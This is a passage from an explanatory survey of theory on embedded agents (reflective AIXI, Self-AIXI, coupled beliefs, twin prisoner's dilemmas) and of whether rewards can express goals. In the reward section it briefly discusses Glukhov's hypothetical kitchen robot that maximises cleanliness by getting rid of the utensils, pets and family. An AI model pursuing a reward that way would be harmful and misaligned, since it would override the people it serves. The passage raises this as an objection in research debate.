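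The engineer has a strong case on logical uncertainty. Chess programs play superbly by estimating the value of positions they have not fully analysed, without a general theory of how to do so. The case on realizability is similar. Language models work well, although no one supposes that their training gave them an exact hypothesis about the whole world. However, they have no guarantee of working well. The robot that wavered between 20% and 80% would not detect anything wrong, because it would be very confident most of the time.

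The reply is weakest on the five-and-ten problem, because an ordinary Q-learner can make the same mistake without proving anything. Suppose it starts by rating both bills at 0 and happens to take the five first. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no later rewards to consider, its rating for the five rises to 2.5. If it always takes the bill with the higher rating, it will take the five forever. As with the spurious proof, the low rating for the ten keeps the learner from taking it, so the rating is never corrected.

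Engineers know this and make their programs explore. After one random try, the Q-learner would rate the ten at 5. After two, it would rate the ten at 7.5. The rating for the five can never exceed 5, so the program would take the ten from then on. Exploration works well for choices that come up often and do little harm when they go wrong. It doesn't work for an agent deciding whether to drop an anvil on its own computer, because the agent can't learn from the result.

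## Agents that predict themselves, 2015 to the present

AIXI has no hypotheses about worlds that contain AIXI. Several researchers have tried to fix this while still having the agent maximise expected reward. They give the agent hypotheses about worlds that contain agents like it, and in the latest versions the hypotheses also cover the agent itself.

Adding missing hypotheses does not work. Suppose two cleaning robots keep meeting at a narrow doorway. Each has a list of policies the other might follow and computes its best policy from that list. If the first robot's best policy is missing from the second robot's list, a designer can add it. But the addition changes the second robot's predictions, so its best policy may change to one missing from the first robot's list. The designer needs lists that each include the best policy the other robot computes from its own list.

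The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that play in a repeated game eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium if every player starts by giving the others' actual policies a positive probability. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own policy. The condition on the players' starting beliefs, called the grain of truth, is realizability for agents that have to predict each other.

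### An oracle that answers questions about itself

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program will ever stop. Normally, only a more powerful oracle can answer the same questions about programs that consult the first one. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved that a single "reflective" oracle can answer questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?" about programs that consult that same oracle.

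A program could be written to make the oracle contradict itself. It queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than a half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be wrong. But a reflective oracle may answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the threshold in the query, which here is a half. If it answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and there is no contradiction.

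Programs can use these answers to find any probability they need. If the true figure is 0.3, the oracle answers no for 1/2, yes for 1/4 and no for 3/8. Ten questions narrow the figure to a range about 0.001 wide.

The robots at the doorway can now predict each other. Suppose a robot scores 1 for going through while the other waits, −1 if both go and collide, and 0 for waiting. If both run the same program on the same input without randomness, they will both go or both wait, and either robot would have scored more by doing the opposite. But if each goes with probability 0.5, the expected score for going is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, the same as for waiting, so choosing at random is consistent with maximising reward. The robots then collide a quarter of the time, even though each correctly predicts the other's probabilities.

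Reflective AIXI considers every environment that a program with access to the oracle can produce. It is itself such a program, so its hypotheses include worlds with other agents of its kind. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that some reflective oracles are limit computable. This means that an ordinary program can make a series of guesses that get closer and closer to the oracle's answers, though nobody can tell when they are close enough. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this is better than any result proved for AIXI itself, unless AIXI is allowed small errors.

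### Predicting one's own next move

Like AIXI, Reflective AIXI plans by assuming that it will choose the best action at every later step. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead predicts its later actions. It has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about which policy it is running. At each step it takes the action a with the highest Q(h, a), the expected reward if, after history h, it takes action a and then acts as it predicts it will.

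Suppose the robot in the two-state kitchen has so far wiped only when the kitchen was dirty and predicts that it will go on doing so. That policy is worth 6.28 when the kitchen starts clean. Wiping the clean kitchen once and then returning to that policy is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 6.28, or about 6.45, so the robot wipes. As it keeps doing this, its predictions about its own behaviour change, and the value it expects rises towards 8, the value of constant wiping. It reaches the best policy while treating only its next action as a choice and predicting its later ones.

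Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI approaches AIXI's performance under certain conditions. One condition is that the policies it considers include the one it actually follows, but they did not show that any large set of policies meets this condition. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, 2025) and another group that included Wyeth and Hutter showed that reflective oracles can supply such a set.

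Another condition is that an unusual action must not make the agent much more pessimistic about its own later behaviour. For example, a robot might predict that if it used the back door, it would then wander about aimlessly. It would therefore never use the back door or discover that it would have carried on sensibly. Meulemans and colleagues proved that, for some choices of the programming language that determines which hypotheses count as simple, an agent with a fixed planning depth never becomes optimal even by its own beliefs. This disproved Catt and colleagues' expectation that any reasonable set of hypotheses would avoid the problem.

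In 2026 Kim and Lee proved that Self-AIXI becomes nearly optimal in the long run even without this condition. The two results are compatible if the agent sometimes acts at random, as Kim and Lee's agent AIQI does, because it would then occasionally use the back door and see how it acts afterwards.

### One sequence for actions and percepts

Self-AIXI's beliefs about itself do not affect its beliefs about the world. Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct way of joining the two, an agent they call joint AIXI. Each of its hypotheses is a program that produces the whole sequence of actions and percepts, each percept being an observation and a reward. Joint AIXI evaluates an action by predicting which percepts would probably follow it in that sequence. Researchers had generally assumed that this approach fails, but nobody had proved it.

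In the simplest test, the world copies the agent's action, so the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. Wyeth and Hutter showed that for some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never learns this. Again and again, the probability it gives to the copied number falls short of 1 by at least some fixed margin, and the probability it gives to the whole record of copying shrinks to zero. AIXI's own predictor avoids this problem because it includes the copying world as a separate hypothesis with a fixed weight, and the probability it gives to the record never drops below that weight.

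A small change, called normalisation, restores learning. The predictor's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Suppose it assigns 0.6 to the copied number and 0.001 to the other one. Normalisation divides both by their total, 0.601, raising the first to 0.998. With this change, the predictor learns any computable deterministic environment, whatever the actions. So in the copying world, the original predictor keeps assigning a substantial probability to the sequence ending, not to the wrong number. Martin and colleagues had interpreted such an ending as the agent's death.

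Neither result settles how joint AIXI would behave. The failure needs an adversary to choose the actions, and no program could produce the sequences that cause it. Joint AIXI might never choose those sequences. But no program among its hypotheses can produce its own choices either, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about them, so Wyeth and Hutter considered the worst case. The positive result covers only worlds without chance, so it would not apply to the kitchen, which gets dirty half the time. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends further.

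### Universes instead of environments

Meulemans and colleagues, most of them at Google and with Hutter among them, combine joint prediction with an oracle. They replace environments with "universes". A universe λ gives the probability of each action the agent might take after a history h, written λ(a | h), and the probability of each percept e that might follow, written λ(e | h, a). The agent gives every universe a weight w and revises the weights after its own actions as well as after percepts:

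w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

Here ρ(a | h) is the average probability that its universes gave to the action. The agent therefore also learns about the rest of the universe by acting.

For example, suppose an agent is about to play a game against another program, and each of them must cooperate or defect. The agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the other program is a copy of itself and a 40% chance that the two are unrelated. It also thinks that any program is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Its universes then have these weights:

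| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Agent defects | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Before choosing, the agent gives the other program a 50% chance of cooperating. If it conditions on its own cooperation, this rises to 80%, because it gives a probability of 0.5 to cooperating itself and 0.4 to both programs cooperating. Meulemans and colleagues call such beliefs coupled. If the agent were certain that the programs were unrelated, it would give each of the four combinations of choices a probability of 0.25, and conditioning on its own choice would leave the estimate at 50%.

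The coupling is measured by comparing the two tables. For the universe in which both cooperate, it is log₂(0.4/0.25), or about 0.68 bits. If that universe is the real one, the upper bound on the agent's total prediction error is lower by the same amount. The actual error may not shrink, but coupling provably cannot make predictions worse on average if the weights are right.

They also prove that an agent that favours short programs always has coupled beliefs. Intuitively, this is because a program for a world with two identical agents has to describe the agent only once.

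### Playing against a twin

The game in the table becomes a prisoner's dilemma if each player receives 3 when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator receives 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Let q be the probability that the other player, the twin, acts as the agent does. Then

expected payoff from cooperating = 3 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 3q

expected payoff from defecting = 1 × q + 5 × (1 − q) = 5 − 4q

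Cooperating is better when 3q exceeds 5 − 4q, which happens when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. In the table q is 80%, so cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting is worth 1.8. An exact copy with the same inputs has a q of 1, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1.

This is evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what an agent should expect on learning that it had taken that action. Causal decision theory counts only what the action brings about. A causal agent would defect, because the twin is in another room and nothing the agent does now can affect the twin's choice. If the twin cooperates, defecting yields 5 instead of 3, and if the twin defects, defecting yields 1 instead of 0. With the beliefs in the table, a causal agent would leave the twin's chance of cooperating at 50% whatever it did, so it would value cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 3.

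Evidential theorists point out that twins who both cooperate get 3 each, while twins who both defect get 1 each. Causal theorists reply that a defector whose twin also defected did as well as it could have, given the twin's choice. On their view, someone who cooperates in order to have a cooperative twin is choosing an act that is evidence of the twin's cooperation but does not cause it.

The objection is most convincing when an action and an outcome share a cause that doesn't involve anyone's reasoning. Suppose robots from a faulty batch tend to wipe at night and also have weak batteries, although wiping does the batteries no harm. A robot that doesn't know its batch might leave the counter dirty because not wiping would be evidence that its battery is good. An evidential theorist can answer that the robot has already noticed its inclination to wipe, so wiping would give it no further evidence.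 That will often be true of an agent that remembers its whole history, but it isn't guaranteed.

The objection is weaker when an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. It relies on comparing defecting with cooperating while holding the copy's choice fixed, but identical programs with identical inputs cannot choose differently, so half of the cases compared are impossible.

Meulemans and colleagues side with evidential theory. They accept that causal reasoning is right for an agent outside the system it models, because its actions are interventions from outside. An embedded agent's deliberation is part of the universe, so in their view treating its choice as an intervention ignores evidence and makes predictions worse. But a causal theorist can use the same evidence to predict what the twin will do and still deny that it is a reason to cooperate, so better predictions do not resolve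 the disagreement over what makes an action rational.

### Equilibria between similar agents

Two agents that reason this way can settle into mutual cooperation. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because either agent could gain by defecting while the other's policy stayed the same. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is the best one according to its own coupled beliefs, and what happens matches what each agent predicts from those beliefs.

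They prove that, in repeated games where everyone can see everyone's moves, their agents come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium. For this to hold, each agent must give positive weight to the true universe, which includes its own policy, and must always give every possible history some probability.

Their main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The two agents are identical but do not know it, and they care only about the current round. In this game, it turns out that they cooperate once they think it more likely than not that they are copies. To add some invented numbers, suppose they start at 10%. They also believe that 5% of unrelated programs always defect, while the others are equally likely to cooperate or defect in each round. Both agents defect at first, and each round in which their moves match makes it more likely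 that they are copies:

| Matching defections so far | Probability of being copies | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | Defect |
| 1 | 17% | Defect |
| 2 | 28% | Defect |
| 3 | 40% | Defect |
| 4 | 50.4% | Cooperate |

They cooperate from the fifth round on. If they had started with a probability of 4%, it would never have risen above about 45%, and they would have defected forever. Both outcomes are subjective embedded equilibria, and only the agents' initial beliefs determine which one occurs. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple universes supports a high starting probability, but how high depends on the programming language.

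Emmy had difficulty evaluating actions that she was certain not to take. Requiring every history to stay possible deals with this, because the agent always gives defection some probability. But that probability may shrink towards zero as the agent learns its own policy. Its beliefs about defecting then depend on how it divides the small remaining probability among the other outcomes. Suppose an agent in the original game is 99.9% sure that both players will cooperate. If it gives the remaining 0.1% to both players defecting, it concludes that defecting would pay 1, and it cooperates. If it gives the 0.1% to defecting while the other player cooperates, it concludes that defecting would pay 5, and it defects.

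For this reason, Meulemans and colleagues also define an "embedded equilibrium", in which all players use the same weights to judge what would happen if a player did something unexpected. The weights might reflect genetic kinship or a designer's decision to have a program play against itself. The theorist has to supply them, just as Savage's decision-maker had to supply a small world. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents in repeated games approach an embedded equilibrium if they all start with exactly the same beliefs.

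Outside repeated games, when agents must also learn what rewards their actions bring, the subjective version rules out almost nothing. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies forms a subjective embedded equilibrium under some set of beliefs. The Q-learner that kept taking the five because it rated the ten at 0 was stuck in much the same way. Coupled beliefs may make this problem worse, because an agent can treat its own departure from habit as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

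An agent outside its world could also cooperate if it had a hypothesis that the environment repeats whatever move it makes. Meulemans and colleagues construct such an agent, which cooperates with its twin because it falsely believes that its cooperation causes the twin's. More generally, a modeller can always replace the coupled beliefs with a single environment that gives the same predictions. A reward-maximisation model can therefore still describe an agent placed inside its own hypotheses, although placing it there provides a better reason for holding the beliefs that lead to cooperation.

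### What the agent still takes for granted

Universes can represent damage to the process that makes the agent's choices, which AIXI's environments cannot. Suppose a robot in a clean kitchen can take a short cut under a shelf. The short cut earns a reward of 1 for that step, compared with 0.8 for wiping, and the kitchen stays clean, but the robot knocks its head and, as a result, never wipes again. The robot has seen this happen to others of its model, and with coupled beliefs it can predict the same for itself.

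Whether the agent acts on that prediction depends on how it plans. The version that Meulemans and colleagues treat as ideal ignores its predictions about its own actions and assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step. It therefore values the short cut at 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2 and wiping at 8, so it takes the short cut. A version that plans only one step, as Self-AIXI does, uses the prediction. Never wiping is worth 1.82 from a clean start, so this version values the short cut at 1 + 0.9 × 1.82 ≈ 2.64 and wipes instead.

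Planning further ahead weakens this protection, because the robot treats more of its later actions as free choices. But the proof that these limited planners become nearly optimal requires their planning depth to grow without limit, unless their hypotheses meet an extra condition like Self-AIXI's. The convergence theorems also assume that the agent keeps following its formula, so they no longer apply once damage stops a robot from following it.

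An agent's deliberate changes to itself raise similar difficulties. Wyeth and Hutter do not know how reflective AIXI would treat the chance to improve itself, and Meulemans and colleagues leave open how an agent could safely rewrite its decision procedure or its goals. Emmy's problem of trusting a successor she cannot predict in detail is therefore unsolved.

Like AIXI, all these agents have unlimited computing power and take no time to compute. Meulemans and colleagues propose another oracle, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the agent's own predictions. Agents that use it can ask only a limited number of questions before each action, which makes them slightly more realistic, but no program can compute the answers. They must also share the same initial beliefs, which agents with a reflective oracle need not do. With either oracle, all the agents must consult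 the same one, and its answers must already be consistent before they meet. Two robots from different makers would have no such shared oracle when they met at the doorway.

In practice, a trained neural network might replace the oracle. Language models that act as agents already predict actions and observations in a single sequence, and a network can predict how two agents will behave without simulating what each thinks the other is thinking. But the network will probably not meet the grain-of-truth condition, and Meulemans and colleagues do not know how much of the benefit would remain.

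## What goals a reward can express, 2004 to the present

Agents that predict themselves still need something to maximise, and somebody has to supply it. In 2004 Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, proposed that we can aptly describe any goal or purpose as an attempt to maximise the expected sum of a reward, a single number that the agent keeps receiving. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this "reward hypothesis" among the field's implicit assumptions, along with a focus on environments instead of agents and the idea that learning means finding a solution.

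The hypothesis could be true even if nobody could find the right reward for a particular goal, or if an agent given that reward learned something else.

### Whether reward is enough

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) made the stronger claim that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward.

"Reward is enough" (2021) gives the example of a kitchen robot whose only reward is for cleanliness, perhaps as judged by a person who occasionally inspects the kitchen. It argues that to maximise this reward, the robot must be able to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, handle them and remember where they are. The robot must also predict mess from what people say and encourage young children to make less of it. On this view, the reward explains why the robot has each ability, and almost any reward might produce a similarly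 wide range of abilities. For example, an agent that earned 1 for every round pebble it collected might have to understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually build a company.

The best evidence at the time was AlphaZero, a program that received 1 for winning a game of Go, −1 for losing and nothing before the end. It learned openings, tactics and endgames together, and discovered new opening sequences. Silver and colleagues also gave their agent limited capacity and an environment that keeps changing while the agent thinks. A lion, for example, may attack an animal that is still deciding whether to run. These features make their agent more realistic than AIXI, though the agent's body still counts as part of the environment.

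Vacslav Glukhov replied in *Reward is not enough* that the kitchen robot could also maximise cleanliness by getting rid of the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. To prevent this, the designer has to add constraints and recheck them whenever the family gets a new pet or has a baby. The designer can write these constraints into the reward, but has then supplied much of the intelligence that the reward was meant to explain. The robot also cannot learn by trial and error that it must not kill anyone.

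This is a strong objection to using cleanliness as the robot's only goal. It is a weaker objection to the claim about intelligence, because a robot would need plenty of intelligence to defeat a whole household. But it undermines the claim that the robot *must* have the listed abilities. If there are no plates, the robot does not need to tell clean ones from dirty ones. The robot in the two-state kitchen is an even simpler case, because it earned the most by wiping at every step, which requires no perception.

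Silver and colleagues could correctly answer that real kitchens are much richer than that one, but this answer makes their hypothesis hard to test. If a successful reward maximiser lacks some ability, one can always conclude that its environment did not require it.

Glukhov also argued that optimising a trade-off could not have produced the error-correcting codes that engineers use to store data, because inventions are human creations. AlphaZero's new openings count against a claim this general.

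### A reward for any policy

Silver and colleagues conceded that a designer can produce any behaviour by choosing a reward that induces it, as with the perverse robot that wiped only clean counters. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives a simple recipe for making any policy optimal if it picks one definite action in each state. The agent receives 1 for taking that action and −1 for taking any other.

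If the goal is just to behave in that way, the reward hypothesis is true, but trivially so. The cook laid her sliced vegetables out in rows to spread them evenly over a platter. If we gave her a reward of 1 for laying them in rows, she would count as a reward maximiser. But we had to watch her first to know what to reward, and a reward explains behaviour only if it lets us predict behaviour in cases we have not yet seen. This one does not let us predict what she would do with a platter that had a marked section for each slice. If we suppose instead that she wants an even spread, we can predict that she would stop making rows, and we could turn out to be wrong.

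### Tasks that no reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked what happens when a task is more than a single policy. They imagined Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice's task can take one of three forms:

- a set of acceptable policies, with all others unacceptable
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
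- a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length.

A ranking can give more information than a choice of the best policy. In a grid with a goal and a fire, for instance, Bob can't tell from the best route to the goal that standing still is better than walking into the fire. A ranking of trajectories could put reaching the goal safely in under thirty steps first, and reaching a halfway point in under twenty steps second.

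Abel and colleagues considered only Markov rewards, which depend on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state, but not on earlier history. They proved that each form of task includes cases that no Markov reward can express.

Two states are enough to show this. Suppose a robot polishes a left counter and a right counter in turn, forever, and can give each a gloss or a matt finish. The householder doesn't mind which finish it uses, as long as it uses the same one on both. The state records only which counter the robot is at. Write L(a) for the reward for using finish a on the left counter and R(b) for using finish b on the right. Starting from the left, the value of a policy is

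V(a, b) = [L(a) + γ × R(b)] / (1 − γ²)

where γ is the discount. It follows that

V(gloss, gloss) + V(matt, matt) = V(gloss, matt) + V(matt, gloss)

because each side contains all four rewards exactly once. If both matching policies were worth more than both mismatched ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward can make exactly the two matching policies optimal.

Changing the discount or the way the robot moves between the counters does not help. An action that is optimal at one counter stays optimal whichever optimal action the robot takes at the other, so any reward that makes both matching policies optimal also makes the mismatched ones optimal. Abel and colleagues used the reverse of this task, in which the agent must take a different action in each state. They also mention an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction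 it picks.

Rewards of 1 and −1 could make either "always gloss" or "always matt" the only optimal policy, but they could not leave the choice between them open. Many ordinary requirements do leave such a choice open. For example, people can drive on the left or the right, as long as they all keep to the same side.

### Finding the reward when there is one

Abel and colleagues also found a fast way to check whether a suitable reward exists and, if so, to construct it. The value of a policy is each reward multiplied by the expected number of times the agent earns it, with later occasions discounted. From a clean start in the two-state kitchen, a robot that wipes only when the kitchen is dirty leaves a clean kitchen alone about 6.9 times and wipes a dirty one about 3.1 times, counted in this way. A robot that always wipes does so in a clean kitchen 10 times. A designer who wants the robot to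 wipe only when the kitchen is dirty therefore needs

6.9 × r(clean, leave) + 3.1 × r(dirty, wipe) > 10 × r(clean, wipe)

With the original rewards of 1, −0.2 and 0.8, the left side is about 6.28 and the right side is 8. If the designer doubles the penalty for wiping a clean kitchen to 0.4, the right side falls to 6 and the desired policy becomes the best.

Each such requirement is a linear inequality in the rewards, and computers can solve large sets of these efficiently. Abel and colleagues proved that it is enough to compare the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them in a single state. But Alice has to know which environment Bob will be working in. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

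In one experiment, they generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. So inexpressible tasks also arise outside specially constructed puzzles, though a random set of policies may not resemble anything a person would want.

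In another experiment, a Q-learner moved around a grid of twelve cells where 35% of its moves slipped sideways. Alice would accept either of two very cautious policies, in which the learner chose a safe direction when next to the fire and relied on slips to make progress. It quickly learned one of these policies from a reward designed by the algorithm, while the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour. But Alice had to know which policies were acceptable before she could design the reward.

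### Preferences over histories

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out to find exactly what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treated a goal as a set of preferences about what happens, leaving the agent to work out how to bring it about. These preferences are over finite histories of observations and actions, and over lotteries among those histories. One policy is better than another if, for every history length beyond some point, the person whose goal it is prefers the lottery that the first policy produces.

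Four of their five axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, applied to histories. Completeness means the person can compare any two lotteries, and transitivity means the person's preferences contain no cycles. Continuity means that, given three ranked lotteries, some gamble between the best and the worst is as good as the middle one. Independence means that parts shared by two lotteries don't affect which one the person prefers.

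The new axiom is called temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a transition, meaning one observation and one action, and let t·A be the lottery A with t added at the start. Every transition must have a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for any lotteries A and B, the person is indifferent between these two gambles:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise A.

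If γ(t) is 1, the chances are even and the person does not care whether A or B comes after t. In general, putting t before both A and B multiplies the difference in their worth by γ(t).

Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences meet all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ for each transition such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where u is the utility of a history, the empty history has a utility of 0, and the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The proof from the axioms is short. The first four guarantee that a utility exists. Since the two gambles are equally good, their expected utilities are equal, and multiplying both by 1 + γ(t) gives

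u(t·A) + γ(t) × u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t) × u(A)

Setting A to the history h and B to the empty history gives u(t·h) = u(t) + γ(t) × u(h), where u(t) is the reward. For example, if one clean step is worth 1 and two in a row are worth 1.9, the discount γ(t) for a clean step is 0.9. A version of the theorem is available in Lean, a proof-checking language.

The discount can differ from one transition to another, which the standard model does not allow. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had reached a similar formula by assuming that the past does not affect how a person compares possible futures. In their version the multiplier can be greater than 1, and a plain sum of rewards requires a stronger assumption.

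### What the axioms exclude

Completeness excludes goals that a person cannot compare, and Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as an example. Being unable to compare two things differs from being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and a banana will take the apple if it comes with a coin. Someone torn between caring for a sick parent and taking a job abroad may be just as torn after the employer raises the salary a little. A designer could pick an exchange rate between the two options, but this would add a judgment the person has not made.

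Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that evolution violates the completeness axiom because nothing ranks organisms in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers. That seems right about evolution, but the axiom concerns one agent's preferences among its own possible histories, and a grasshopper's preferences could still be complete.

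Transitivity excludes only cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which few people would call a goal. Continuity excludes absolute priorities. Suppose a householder prefers a clean kitchen to a dirty one but would accept no risk of the robot injuring a child to get it clean. A gamble between a clean kitchen and an injured child is then worse than a dirty kitchen if there is any chance of injury, and better if there is none. No gamble is exactly as good as a dirty kitchen, so no reward represents this preference, and a designer can only approximate it by making the penalty for an injury very large.

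The independence axiom excludes limits on averages. Suppose a robot's expected noise must not exceed 1. It can use a vacuum cleaner, which scores 3 for cleaning but makes 2 units of noise, or a broom, which scores 1 and is silent. The vacuum cleaner breaks the limit, so the broom is better. Now suppose a coin toss first decides whether the robot cleans at all. The vacuum cleaner's expected noise falls to 1, which is allowed, and its expected score is 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the broom, so the vacuum cleaner is now better. This reversal violates independence, because the coin toss adds the same chance of doing nothing to both options.

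Without the coin, the robot does best by choosing each tool half the time, which gives an average score of 2. No reward can make this the only optimal policy. If the designer subtracts 1 for each unit of noise, each tool earns a reward of 1, so choosing at random is optimal, but so is vacuuming every time. Hamidi and Deacon argue that animals have goals of this kind, such as gathering food while keeping risk within a survival budget.

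However, neighbours hear the noise the robot actually makes, not the average of what it might have made. If the aim is to keep the week's total under a limit, each history either meets the limit or does not. A large but finite penalty for exceeding the limit is then compatible with independence, though the robot has to remember how much noise it has made.

Another response is to keep separate rewards for cleaning and noise. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* criticises Silver and colleagues for assuming that reward is a single number. Miura proved in 2022 that several rewards can express strictly more goals than a single reward can, but Bowling and colleagues point out that the additional goals break at least one of the axioms. Someone who thinks a goal has to be rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense will count this against those goals, while someone who doesn't will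 count it against the axioms.

The fifth axiom excludes the matching counters. Gloss on the right is better than matt if the left has a gloss finish, and worse if the left is matt. Under the axiom, putting the same transition before two histories can shrink the difference between them or leave it unchanged, but it can't reverse their order. The axiom also excludes many other situated goals, such as taking turns, returning what one has borrowed or not serving the same dinner two nights running.

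An aversion to risk can violate two axioms at once. In an example based on one from Bowling and colleagues, a robot receives a payoff of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second payoff of 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of its first payoff, its total is always 1. Suppose a designer scores each policy by its average total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 then scores 0.75 and choosing the opposite scores 1, so the robot should choose the opposite, which requires it to remember its first payoff.

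Bowling and colleagues attribute this failure to the fifth axiom and suggest adding the missing information to the state. That would produce the right behaviour here, but the designer's scoring rule also violates independence. If each policy had a 50% chance of being replaced by a total of 3, the two would score about 0.19 and −1, and the preference would reverse. Adding the information to the state is therefore not enough to turn this goal into a sum of rewards.

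### Putting the past back

If the reward can depend on the whole history, the fifth axiom is unnecessary. The reward for a transition t after a history h can simply be the amount that t adds to the utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

When we add up these rewards, everything cancels except the utility of the complete history. A sum of rewards can therefore express any preferences that meet the first four axioms.

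A reward that depends on the whole history can require a lot of memory. If ten transitions are possible at each step, there are 10²⁰ histories of twenty steps, and each may call for a different reward. Bowling and colleagues note that such a reward may be impossible to compute for a bounded agent, or for an outside observer who has to supply it. A defender of the framework can always expand the state, and including the whole history is the limit of that expansion.

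Most goals need far less. The polishing robot only has to remember the last finish it used, though no reward could express its task without that memory. If it receives a reward of 1 whenever its new finish matches the last one, polishing everything gloss or everything matt is worth 9 with a discount of 0.9, and every mismatch lowers the total.

Reward machines are a systematic way of adding this kind of memory. *RM-VLM* (2026) builds them from task descriptions in ordinary language. It defines a reward machine as a finite set of memory states, with rules for moving between them and a reward for each move. The rules respond to simple facts about the world, such as "the counter is glossy". The polishing robot's machine would need three states: nothing polished yet, last finish gloss and last finish matt. The reward is Markov again once the agent's state includes the machine's state, so standard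 learning methods work. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent has to collect gold or platinum and take it to a market. It earns 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum, but nothing if it does things in the wrong order or steps on a trap.

A finite-state machine cannot count without limit. To check that a robot has put back as many plates as it took out, the machine needs a separate state for each possible number of missing plates. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) describes extensions that can handle numbers or use a stack or counters as memory. With two or more counters, such a machine can compute anything a computer can. A finite-state machine would be enough for a kitchen, where the number of plates is limited, but someone still has to realise that missing plates matter.

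### Goals with more structure

Some researchers think a reward is a poor way to write down a goal even when it can express one. Davidson and Gureckis (2024), in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that rewards alone suit neither people who give goals to machines nor agents that set their own. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare a reward to a sentence, and the preference about behaviour that it expresses to the sentence's meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and doubling every reward leaves the preferences unchanged. Other notations, such as logical formulas and programs that produce rewards, can express the same preferences.

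One advantage of goals over policies is that they can be combined. In Abel and Ho's example, a rat can go for a big cheese and a small blue one, or for the big cheese and a small pink one. If we average the two routes, the rat may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones, whereas combining the goals first lets it find a route that collects all three.

This also shows what is wrong with the recipe of 1 and −1, which records a route but not its purpose. If we add together the rewards it gives for the two routes, then wherever the routes disagree, either move earns 1 − 1 = 0, and the rat has no reason to choose one over the other. If we instead give a reward for each cheese and add those together, the rat has a reason to collect them all.

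*The Reward Hypothesis is False* identifies "modal" goals as another kind that no single Markov reward can express. A modal goal, such as always being able to return to a charger, concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does. A designer who knew the floor plan could penalise every square from which the agent couldn't return, but this reward might be wrong if somebody moved a chair.

### Which situated goals fit

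The axioms allow a great deal of situated action. A reward can depend on any detail that the agent observes, so it can express a goal like "wipe the counter unless someone is cooking". The goal also doesn't have to specify the improvised steps, glances and rearrangements that a skilled person uses to achieve it, because these belong to the policy.

An ordinary Markov reward can express even a goal that depends on the past, if the past has left a visible trace. Suppose the polishing robot can see the left counter while it works on the right one. Its observation then includes the left counter's finish, so the reward can be 1 when the right counter matches. The left counter serves as the robot's memory, as the rows of vegetables did for the cook. A promise written on a kitchen calendar works the same way, but the agent has to remember a promise that nobody wrote down.

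Bowling and colleagues also extend their theorem to a designer whose preferences concern their own observations, which may include things the agent cannot see. For example, a householder who can see grease that the robot's camera misses could have a goal that meets all five axioms, but the robot could not work out the reward for itself and would have to receive it from the householder.

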